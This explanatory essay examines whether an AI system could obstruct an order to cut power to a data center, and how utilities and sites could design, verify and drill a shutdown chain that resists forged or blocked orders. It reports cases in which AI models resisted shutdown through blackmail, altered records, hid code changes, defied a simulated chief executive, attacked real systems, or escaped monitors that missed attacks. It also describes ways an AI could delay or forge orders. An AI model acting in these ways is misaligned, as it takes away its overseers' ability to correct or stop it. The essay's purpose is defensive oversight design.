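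The monitors miss many attacks. For a risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic ran 40 simulated attacks past its monitoring ten times each. According to Axios, the monitoring caught eight of them in all ten runs, 12 in only some runs, and 20 in none. The evaluation nonprofit METR spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system and found several new weaknesses, some of which the company has fixed. Opus 4.6 is no longer a recent model, so the current figures may be better.

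Lopsided reasoning is harder to monitor, because a monitor that reads a model's reasoning may flag nothing if it finds a plausible excuse for each action. Järviniemi and colleagues note that, for this reason, one of Anthropic's monitors would probably have missed Mythos 5's behavior in a similar incident at the company. The people responsible for declaring an emergency could therefore receive no alert, even though the AI had falsified nothing.

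Most of the evidence that a model would resist its own shutdown comes from staged scenarios. In 2025, Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 in a simulated company where it faced replacement. The Jerusalem Post reported that the model tried blackmail or similar misconduct in as many as 96 percent of the scenarios. In one run, it threatened to reveal a fictional executive's affair. Anthropic has since reported substantial progress on those tests, but some agents in its later simulations still altered records, hid a code change or steered a human coworker.

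A model may also defy the chain of command for reasons many people would approve of. In a scenario described by The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026), Claude found that a new model seemed to have failed a safety test, and it kept raising the alarm after a simulated version of Anthropic's chief executive told it to stop. The researchers built the scenario to provoke a conflict, so it can't show how often this would happen in real use. But an AI that is willing to defy the chief executive could also do so when it is mistaken.

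Other evidence points the other way. Anthropic reviewed earlier incidents in which Claude had attacked real systems during exercises, and found that the models did not stray from the exercise, coordinate with other agents or hide evidence, and that some tried to stop. That doesn't sound like a system plotting against its operators. However, the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face did work together, so the lack of coordination may not hold for other companies' models.

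### How a utility comes to depend on AI

Institutional capture, in which an organization's decisions come to serve an outside party instead of its own purpose, would be slower and harder to see. Here the outside party would be an AI system, and nobody would need to forge an order. A control room that relies on a particular AI to do its work will be reluctant to switch it off and may no longer know how to operate without it.

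Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) write in *Load-Bearing*, a December paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, that AI is becoming essential to managing the energy grid. They expect it to gradually displace human workers, leaving fewer chances for people to step in or reverse course. They compare this with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet and took on cyber threats they still struggle with. The paper is about resilience in general and doesn't argue that an AI would seek control of a utility.

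So far, utilities mostly use AI for work that doesn't directly involve operating breakers. *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand* (Wilden, 2026) lists demand forecasting and prioritizing maintenance. The South Carolina utility Santee Cooper is working with Google on forecasting, according to a headline in Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*. A bad forecast can cause problems, but it can't prevent a breaker from opening.

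AI is moving closer to the grid's control desk, though. The US Energy Department's Genesis Mission is paying for tools that help manage grid operations and support operators in real time (Larson, 2026, *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*). *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’* (Walton, 2026) reports that the state's regulators began auditing how gas, water and electric utilities use AI on September 17, 2026.

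This kind of dependence would build up in stages. Suppose a utility buys a tool that sorts alarms and suggests responses. The tool is usually right, so operators check it less. The utility then runs the control room with fewer people because the tool does part of the work. A few years later, most of the operators have never handled a difficult shift without it. If an order then arrives to disconnect a data center and the tool rates it as a probable hoax, the operators have little experience of their own to help them judge whether that rating is right.

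They may also be unable to find out why the tool reached that conclusion. One expert told Wilden that most utilities could not retrace an AI system's inputs, actions and reasons. If that estimate is even roughly right, an investigator would have trouble telling an ordinary error from interference.

Opening the breaker might also switch off the control room's AI tool. Pendleton and colleagues point out that the power system increasingly depends on AI, which itself depends on the power system. If the tool runs in the data center that the utility has to disconnect, the control room loses it while dropping hundreds of megawatts of load. Suppliers often run their services from more than one site, so the interruption might be short, but the utility would need to know that beforehand.

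Utilities also have a financial reason to be reluctant. A data center drawing a steady 500 MW uses about 4.4 million megawatt-hours a year, which costs around $263 million at an assumed price of $60 per megawatt-hour. A utility will think hard before cutting off a customer that size on the basis of one telephone call, even if no AI has advised the utility.

Losing skilled staff may be the hardest loss to reverse. In *People are critical infrastructure, too*, Hirniak (2026) warns that utilities will lose talent to technology companies unless they do more to keep it. Hirniak runs a staffing company and so has a stake in the subject, but the worry is reasonable. Crews in Ukraine restored power by hand within hours of the 2015 attack, but a utility that has lost those skills can't regain them that quickly.

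Automation is also least reliable when a utility would most need those crews. Sharma and Pursiainen (2026) argue in *Resilience Meets Autonomy* that AI in critical infrastructure copes well with uncertainty that statistics can describe, but badly with cascading failures and crises outside its training. No utility has records of a crisis like disconnecting a large AI campus against its owner's wishes.

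There is less evidence that AI advice distorts people's judgment at work. Anthropic analyzed about 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025 and found that roughly one in 1,300 had the potential to severely distort the user's view of reality. Those conversations took place on a consumer product. Control-room operators have training, colleagues and instruments, and nobody seems to have published a comparable figure for them.

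### Capture by an AI and lobbying by its owner

Corporate lobbying may leave the public with worse rules, but it isn't an AI corrupting the chain of command. When data center companies lobbied in Texas for a day's warning before a disconnection, they were pursuing their own aims, and legislators knew who was asking. Other large industries also argue against rules they dislike, hire former regulators and threaten to build elsewhere.

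Capture by an AI would mean that its output steered decisions toward an outcome that neither its owner nor the institution had chosen. Executives who ask a model to draft a letter opposing a shutdown law, then read it and send it, are still lobbying. It would be capture if the model covertly slanted its advice to several departments so that the company never installed a working cut-off, and the company would be among those harmed.

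An executive who refuses to shut a site down because of the lost revenue can look identical from outside to one who refuses because an AI-written analysis concluded that the alarm was false. Colgan and colleagues draw a similar line between a developer that is unwilling to act and one whose systems have been compromised. A court order can deal with the unwilling executive. The misinformed executive may obey it too, but sincerely believes there is nothing to stop and will tell everyone so until the order arrives.

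An auditor can partly check for this by asking who chose the goal, and whether the decision would still be justified if someone set aside the AI's contribution and relied on the instrument readings. There is no published case of a utility, regulator or court coming under the influence of an AI in this sense. Calling every close relationship between a utility and an AI company "capture" would make a real case harder to spot.

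### Reasons for doubt

Software can do little to stop a person on site from cutting the power. That person can open a breaker by hand, lock it and test the conductor with a meter, and no remote command can remove the padlock. The attackers in Ukraine lost control of the substations as soon as crews reached them, and an AI with no body would be in a worse position than those attackers because it couldn't send anyone to the site.

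The people on site would also be hard to fool for long. They can hear whether a generator is running and ask a colleague face to face whether an email was real. If the facility manager has told an engineer in person to shut down a hall, a message from an unfamiliar account is unlikely to change the engineer's mind.

The number of organizations involved also makes the chain harder to corrupt. Executives, the utility, the grid operator, the fire service, a judge and a governor have separate staff, telephones and records. An AI would have to deceive or delay several of them at once without their checking with one another, and one clumsy attempt would probably convince them all that the emergency was real.

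The record supports the skeptics as well. Nobody has documented an AI blocking a power cut, forging an order to a utility or taking over a regulator. The misbehavior researchers have documented mostly happened in tests with safeguards off, and simple obstacles stopped much of it. UK AISI contained its incident within about an hour of discovering it, according to its *Incident Report*.

The scenario itself is also open to doubt, because an AI able to deceive a utility, a court and a data center's night shift could probably find somewhere else to run, and would have little reason to interfere with one building's power.

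### What is left of the argument

The physical part of the skeptics' case is close to decisive. If trained people are at the switchgear, know every source of power and have decided to shut it off, an AI could do very little to stop them.

But a hand-operated breaker only helps after someone has decided to open it. The AI doesn't need to touch the switchgear if the people who would give the order are still arguing about whether the logs are right. This part of the argument has the best evidence. Models have already invented people and reports, monitors have missed things, and a model's own account of what it would do has proved unreliable, none of which required access to a power system.

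Having several organizations in the chain protects against a forged shutdown, because a forger has to get past more than one of them. It also helps when one can replace another, as when a judge orders a shutdown that an executive refuses to order. But at an ordinary site with backup generators, the utility and the site's staff both have to act to cut the power. The second organization then gives an AI another way to keep the computers running, since delaying either one is enough.

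An AI could plausibly interfere with an order in transit, depending on the site. If it has no access to the company's telephones, email or building controls, it could do little to a spoken instruction between two people who know each other. It could do far more if it manages the company's messages or, as in the white paper's scenario, has already stolen credentials. To assess a site, a planner can list the systems an order would pass through and check which of them the AI can reach.

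The lack of known interference is weak reassurance, because nobody is publicly known to have ordered a power cut to stop an AI, and without such an order there is nothing to interfere with. The doubt about an AI that could move elsewhere narrows the danger, but it leaves the middle range of systems that concern Colgan and colleagues, which can confuse people but are stuck on hardware that officials can find. Cutting the power would work only on those systems anyway.

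The idea that an AI would deliberately capture institutions remains speculation, but dependence on AI is real and would slow a shutdown whether or not any system intended it. Dependence also weakens the skeptics' best argument, which assumes that enough people can run the grid and the switchgear by hand.

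## Designing and testing a chain that resists both kinds of failure

Any check strict enough to stop a forged order will sometimes stop a genuine one, because real officials also miss calls, lose codes and phone from unfamiliar numbers. The political scientist Peter Feaver called the equivalent problem with nuclear weapons the "always/never dilemma", because they should always work on a legitimate order and never without one. A false shutdown of a data center is less serious than unauthorized use of a nuclear weapon, because staff can turn the power back on.

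*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes the same trade-off as one between stopping too little and stopping too much. Its first example, an escalator, shows that people can fail to act even when anyone may stop the machine without asking permission. In February 2026, a man fell at the bottom of an escalator in a Massachusetts subway station and his shirt caught in the steps. People walked past for more than 20 minutes before a transit employee stopped the escalator, and the man died ten days later.

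Perez also had two language models classify about 1,400 incidents from a public database of AI harms. In roughly 80 percent of the 1,213 that Perez kept, nobody stopped the system. That suggests people fail to stop a harmful system more often than they stop a harmless one by mistake, but a database of AI harms would contain few cases of the second kind.

### What a call-back is worth

Suppose a site receives one genuine shutdown order every 50 years and one false order every five years. These rates are only illustrative, because nobody has measured either. Over 50 years, an engineer who obeyed every order would act on ten false orders and one genuine one, on average, so the chance that a given order is genuine is about 9 percent.

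Now suppose the engineer makes a call-back check that passes 99 percent of genuine orders and 1 percent of false ones. On average, 0.0198 genuine orders and 0.002 false ones get through each year. An order that passes therefore has about a 91 percent chance of being genuine (0.0198 ÷ 0.0218). False shutdowns fall from one every five years to one every 500.

A check that normally passes 99 percent of genuine orders might pass only 80 percent if the contact list is out of date or nobody answers at night. It would then block 20 genuine orders in every 100 instead of one. An order that passed would still be 89 percent likely to be genuine, almost as likely as before. A site that judged its check only by how rarely it obeyed forged orders would not notice that it was blocking more genuine ones.

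Whether to act before finishing the check depends on the stakes. At these rates, obeying an unverified order does less harm on average than ignoring it only if blocking a real shutdown would cost more than ten times as much as carrying out a false one. A one-day false shutdown of a 100 MW site loses about $3 million in revenue, so the threshold is around $30 million, before counting any damage. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) proposes a simpler rule, that officials act once the harm from an incident is about as large as the harm from containing it. That rule works if the emergency is certain, but in this example doubt about the order raises the threshold tenfold.

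Engineers can usually verify an order while preparing to carry it out. One person can call to confirm it while another walks to the switchgear and a third warns the tenants. In Strasbourg, 52 minutes passed between the order and the grid cut, so a five-minute call during that time need not have delayed it. Working in parallel is probably the simplest way to ease the trade-off between speed and verification, but it requires more than one person on shift.

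### How many people should approve

A second example covers approval by several people. Suppose each approver is reachable with probability 0.9, a reachable approver always agrees to a genuine order, and a forger can fool each approver with probability 0.1. The third column assumes that the approvers fail independently. The last column adds a 5 percent chance that a single attack corrupts all of them, for example through a shared email system.

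| Approvals needed | Genuine orders approved | Forged orders approved | Forged orders approved, with the shared risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of one | 90% | 10% | 14.5% |
| Two of two | 81% | 1% | 6.0% |
| Two of three | 97.2% | 2.8% | 7.7% |
| Three of five | 99.1% | 0.9% | 5.8% |

Requiring both of two people to approve an order stops nearly all forgeries, but it also blocks almost one genuine order in five. Adding a third person and letting any two approve lets most of those genuine orders through. A forger then succeeds by fooling exactly two people (3 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 2.7 percent) or all three (0.1 percent), for a total of 2.8 percent.

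The shared risk undoes most of that protection. The forger now succeeds through the shared risk in 5 percent of cases and in 2.8 percent of the remaining 95 percent, for a total of about 7.7 percent. Going from three approvers to five lowers this only to 5.8 percent, and no number of approvers can bring it below 5 percent. Halving the shared risk while keeping three approvers helps more, lowering the total to 5.2 percent.

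Three managers who read the same dashboard, or ask the same AI assistant whether an order looks real, may be little better than one at detecting a forged order. If they share a telephone system, a single failure could make all of them unreachable. A site could instead draw its approvers from different organizations with separate systems, such as the landlord, the tenant and the utility. These approvers would take longer to reach, and some would know less about the building.

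Sites also need an exception for emergencies in which waiting for a second approval could kill someone. A forger will claim that there is such an emergency. Limiting the exception to danger that staff can see for themselves, such as smoke or an injured colleague, would let them act quickly in a fire without relying on a caller's word.

### Contact lists and signed orders

A call-back depends on an accurate contact list. The list should name desks that are staffed around the clock, because individuals go on holiday and change jobs. It should also state what each desk may order, and there should be a paper copy. An amendment in the UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026) would have required data center operators to provide secure channels for a minister's shutdown orders, but it was part of the proposal that the government rejected in September.

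The same check has to apply to cancellations. If staff verify an order to shut down but accept any message that calls it off, a forger can block a genuine shutdown with one email.

Software that receives orders needs to check them too. Perez describes an AI agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and gave its administrative privileges to a stranger who had only changed their display name to match the owner's.

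A digital signature offers stronger proof than a voice or a display name. The issuing agency keeps a secret key, and the site holds a matching public key that it received beforehand. The agency's software computes the signature from the secret key and the text of the order. The site's software can use the public key to confirm that someone with the secret key signed exactly those words. If anyone changes "hall 3" to "hall 8", the signature no longer matches. The order also needs a date, an expiry time and a serial number, so that the site can reject an old order if someone sends it again.

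A digital signature can't show that the official had legal authority to give the order or wasn't deceived into giving it. Anyone who steals the key can forge valid signatures, while a lost key or an expired certificate can block a genuine order. Signing also depends on computers, which people may not trust during an AI emergency. For an order that a site might receive once in decades, a call to a staffed desk is probably more dependable, because staff use telephones every day. Signatures make more sense between organizations that exchange orders often enough to keep the signing system working.

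### A person at the switch or a remote command

Cutting off one building is technically easy. Hall, in *What even is an AI kill switch?*, quotes Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the research institute RAND: "You literally unplug a cable." Vermeer worries that the people who control the cable have little incentive to pull it, since a shutdown costs the company money and helps its competitors.

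Remote disconnection can take seconds and works even if the site operator is unwilling or absent. But intruders can also use it to open breakers, as they did in Ukraine in 2015. The person sending the command may also be unable to tell whether it worked, which someone at the switchgear could check with a meter. Idaho National Laboratory's *Digital Assurance for Large Load Growth* (2026) warns that operators lack assured digital visibility and control of large loads.

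Gruetzemacher recommends keeping a physical, human-controlled way to shut down large-scale power generation and distribution that nobody can bypass "through cyber means alone". A site could do this and still allow remote shutdown. Either a remote command or a person on the premises could open a breaker, but only a person on the premises could close it. An intruder could then cause a false shutdown but couldn't reverse a genuine one. That would suit a site with working backup. At a site without it, the operator might reasonably want someone on the premises to confirm a remote command.

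Mark Nitzberg of the University of California, Berkeley, suggested to Hall that AI chips could run only while they receive a message from the authorities every minute. An AI couldn't keep itself running by intercepting a shutdown order, because the authorities would only have to stop sending the messages. Gruetzemacher likewise argues that an automatic cut-off should disconnect the system by default if someone tampers with it.

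Stopping the chips when messages fail to arrive causes more false shutdowns. One message a minute is 525,600 a year. If one message in a million went missing and a single gap stopped the chips, a site would shut down for no reason about once every two years. Designers could deal with random losses by allowing several missed messages before a shutdown, but anyone who cut the communications line could still take the site offline.

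Gruetzemacher would reserve automatic cut-offs mainly for accidents, such as AI systems reacting to one another faster than people can follow. Against a system that is resisting, people should authorize one step at a time and hold each until they have verified that it worked. Gruetzemacher also advises against automating the most drastic shutdowns, which could take down power and industry across a region, because a false alarm would do too much damage. The choice is less clear-cut for a single data center, where automatically isolating one hall's network would be easier to justify than automatically cutting power to the whole site.

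### Turning the power back on

Most rules for stopping AI give little guidance on restarting it. Perez examined 40 laws, standards and company policies on AI and found that only seven set binding requirements for stopping a system. None of the 40 fully explains who coordinates a stop, what evidence to preserve or when operation may resume.

A data center could restart in stages, as Anthropic did when it restored access to its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models in 2026. A June order had barred foreign nationals from using the models, and Anthropic cut off everyone because it couldn't sort its users by nationality. It then restored access gradually, finishing on July 1, after it had trained a filter to block the known way around the models' safeguards. Each stage gave people a chance to find problems before the next, which would be just as useful in a data center.

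Restoring power too early could waste the whole effort because, as Gruetzemacher points out, an AI still on the servers would no longer be contained. The paper suggests disconnecting networks before the power returns and starting data centers in a "safe mode" for diagnosis. It also recommends that two people authenticate themselves physically before a power system restarts. The British amendments would have required the operator to report the incident and take measures to prevent a repeat before resuming.

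But strict restart rules make a false shutdown much more disruptive, because a site that obeyed a forged order could spend weeks documenting an emergency that never happened. The site needs a faster procedure for these cases. The supposed issuer first confirms through a call-back that it never gave the order, and two people then approve the restart once the electrical checks are done. The same procedure has to catch a forged message claiming that a genuine order was a hoax.

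After a genuine shutdown, neither the site operator nor the official who gave the order should decide alone when to restore power. The operator loses money every hour, and the official may be reluctant to admit a mistake. An independent technical team could certify that the AI is gone or contained, while the site's electricians separately decide whether the equipment is safe to energize. UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, an earlier version of the British proposal, would also have let the High Court vary or cancel the requirements and order compensation. The prospect of compensation might make operators less likely to resist the order, but a court would act too slowly to limit the first day's damage.

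Correcting a mistake also takes preparation. In January 2018, an employee of Hawaii's emergency agency mistook a drill for a real attack and sent a missile warning to phones across the state. The agency took 38 minutes to send a correction, partly because it had no message ready.

### Hospitals and others who depend on the site

Cutting power to a data center can disrupt a hospital, because the hospital's patient records and appointment system may run on servers there. The hospital itself normally keeps its power unless the two share a circuit. In July 2022, a record heat wave disabled both data centers of Guy's and St Thomas', a London hospital trust. Doctors and nurses went back to paper, the trust postponed appointments, and the disruption lasted for weeks.

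The site operator can ask each tenant in advance which services would endanger someone if they stopped, whether those services can run elsewhere and how long the move would take. A cloud company may not know this about its customers, so it has to ask them in turn. Hospitals and other users also need their own plans. McEachran (2026), in *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'*, advises organizations to plan for a shutdown of the AI tools they use, which could happen even if their own servers were unaffected.

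Gruetzemacher warns that losing power infrastructure could affect life-support equipment for billions of people. That danger comes from shutting down whole grids and has little to do with one building. But Gruetzemacher also argues that officials are more likely to authorize a shutdown if they know the harm will be manageable, and this applies at any scale. If nobody knows whether a data center serves a hospital, a cautious official has good reason to wait. Better information about a site's users therefore helps prevent both blocked shutdowns and accidental harm.

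A narrow order does less damage than a broad one. If the AI is confined to one tenant's hall, staff may be able to isolate that hall and leave the rest of the building running. A warning would help hospitals that rely on the building prepare, but the delay would also give the AI time to copy itself elsewhere. Cutting the suspect tenant's network connection first could give the hospitals some time. A blanket exemption for buildings that host hospital systems would be a mistake, because the dangerous AI might be running in one of them.

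Disconnecting several data centers at once can also disturb the grid for everyone else. This happened in Virginia in July 2024, when 60 data centers dropped off the grid together, according to Harvard's Belfer Center. An official who wants to stop an AI at many sites should involve the grid operator beforehand and, if time allows, disconnect the sites one after another.

### A kill switch as a target

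A dependable way to cut power would also be useful to an attacker. The Cambridge security researchers Ross Anderson and Shailendra Fuloria raised this objection to a plan for 47 million British meters that energy companies could turn off remotely. The companies wanted to move customers with unpaid bills to prepayment without going to court. Light Blue Touchpaper's *Who controls the off switch?* (2010), a post announcing the researchers' paper, calls the remote off switch a "strategic vulnerability" and warns that the nation's enemies might use it to cut off the electricity supply.

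Critics of the AI Kill Switch Act make a similar argument. The CyberScoop opinion piece *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip's mistakes* calls a mandatory kill switch a backdoor, a deliberate weakness that attackers will try to exploit. It argues that as banks, power grids and water systems come to rely on AI agents, the switch would become a point of failure in all of them. The Washington Examiner's *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) goes further in its headline. That claim is too strong for a switch at one building, where a false shutdown would be recoverable, though expensive and perhaps dangerous.

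The Clipper Chip was a 1993 encryption device from the US National Security Agency with built-in access for the government. The CyberScoop piece concedes that the comparison is imperfect, since the chip put secrecy at risk while a kill switch threatens availability. The chip's history also partly supports the other side. The flaw that researcher Matt Blaze published in 1994 let users encrypt their messages while preventing the government from reading them, which is closer to blocking a shutdown order than to forging one.

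The best reply to the critics is that utilities can already open their breakers and site staff can already stop the generators, with or without a written procedure for an AI emergency. A good procedure makes a forged order less likely to succeed than it is now. The objection is much stronger against new remote controls, especially a single national system that could reach every site. An attacker who took over that system could stop dozens of data centers and destabilize the grid, whereas fooling one site's staff would stop only that site.

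This is a good reason to keep each site's chain of command separate and to require further approval for any order covering several sites. Britain did introduce remotely switchable meters, but its system requires disconnection commands to be digitally signed and can hold them back if a supplier sends an unusual number. An AI shutdown system could use a similar limit, which several officials acting together could override in a real national emergency.

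The CyberScoop piece also asks why foreign governments would want American AI agents that Washington could order shut down. The concern is reasonable for software a US company controls from abroad. It applies less to electricity, because a data center's host country already has authority over the local grid.

The piece recommends mandatory security testing, stronger security requirements and clear liability rules instead of a kill switch. These measures would probably make an emergency less likely, but they wouldn't stop a system that was already out of control. Lord Clement-Jones had that situation in mind when he called the proposed British powers a "vital safety net", as Kelly reported.

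### Drills with a stopwatch

A useful drill starts when someone decides on a shutdown and ends when a meter shows that every source of power is off. Observers record the time at each handover so they can tell whether a 90-minute shutdown was delayed by finding an official or by reaching a breaker. Another exercise could begin before anyone knows which building to shut down. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists finding the hardware among the capabilities authorities may need in an emergency.

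Most sites can't cut all their power for practice, but they can test the parts of a shutdown separately. They can call the approvers at 3 a.m., have engineers walk through the switching steps without operating anything, and occasionally shut down one hall after moving its work elsewhere. Some of the practice orders should be forged, with a supervisor ready to step in before anyone touches a live breaker.

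| Safeguard | What to measure | What a failed drill looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Contacts and call-backs | Minutes until the right desk confirms or denies the order | The listed number goes to voicemail, or the engineer uses a number that the caller supplied |
| Approval by several people | How often enough approvers answer in time, and how often they reject a false order | The second approver agrees only because the first one did |
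| Signed orders | Time to verify a good order, and whether altered or expired ones fail | Nobody on shift can use the software, or it accepts last year's order |
| Person at the switch | Minutes until a meter shows that each source is off | The grid feed opens, the generators start, and the team reports success |
| Remote disconnection | Time to open the breaker and confirm its position | The screen shows an open breaker while the circuit is still live |
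| Authority to restore power | Time to recover from a false order, and whether staff refuse an improper restart | A manager restores power after an unverified message that the emergency is over |
| Protection of other users | Time for essential services to move to another site | The hospital's second site needs a login server that was in the first |
| The drill program itself | Whether staff were surprised and observers timed every handover | Everyone knew the date, or the exercise stopped after the telephone call |

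Frequent drills tend to make staff assume that any order is a drill. If a site held one every month, only about one order in 600 would be a genuine emergency at the rates in the first example. The remedy is for staff to respond the same way each time, until an observer with them identifies the exercise just before the final switching step. The observer needs to be someone they already know, since a forger could call a real emergency a drill.

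Drills can't quickly confirm that a check passes 99 percent of genuine orders. If the check passes every genuine order in a series of tests, its highest plausible failure rate is about three divided by the number of tests, by a common rule of thumb. Confirming 99 percent would therefore take about 300 drills without a failure, or 25 years of monthly drills at one site. Twenty-five similar sites could do it in a year if they shared their results, including the failures that companies usually keep to themselves.
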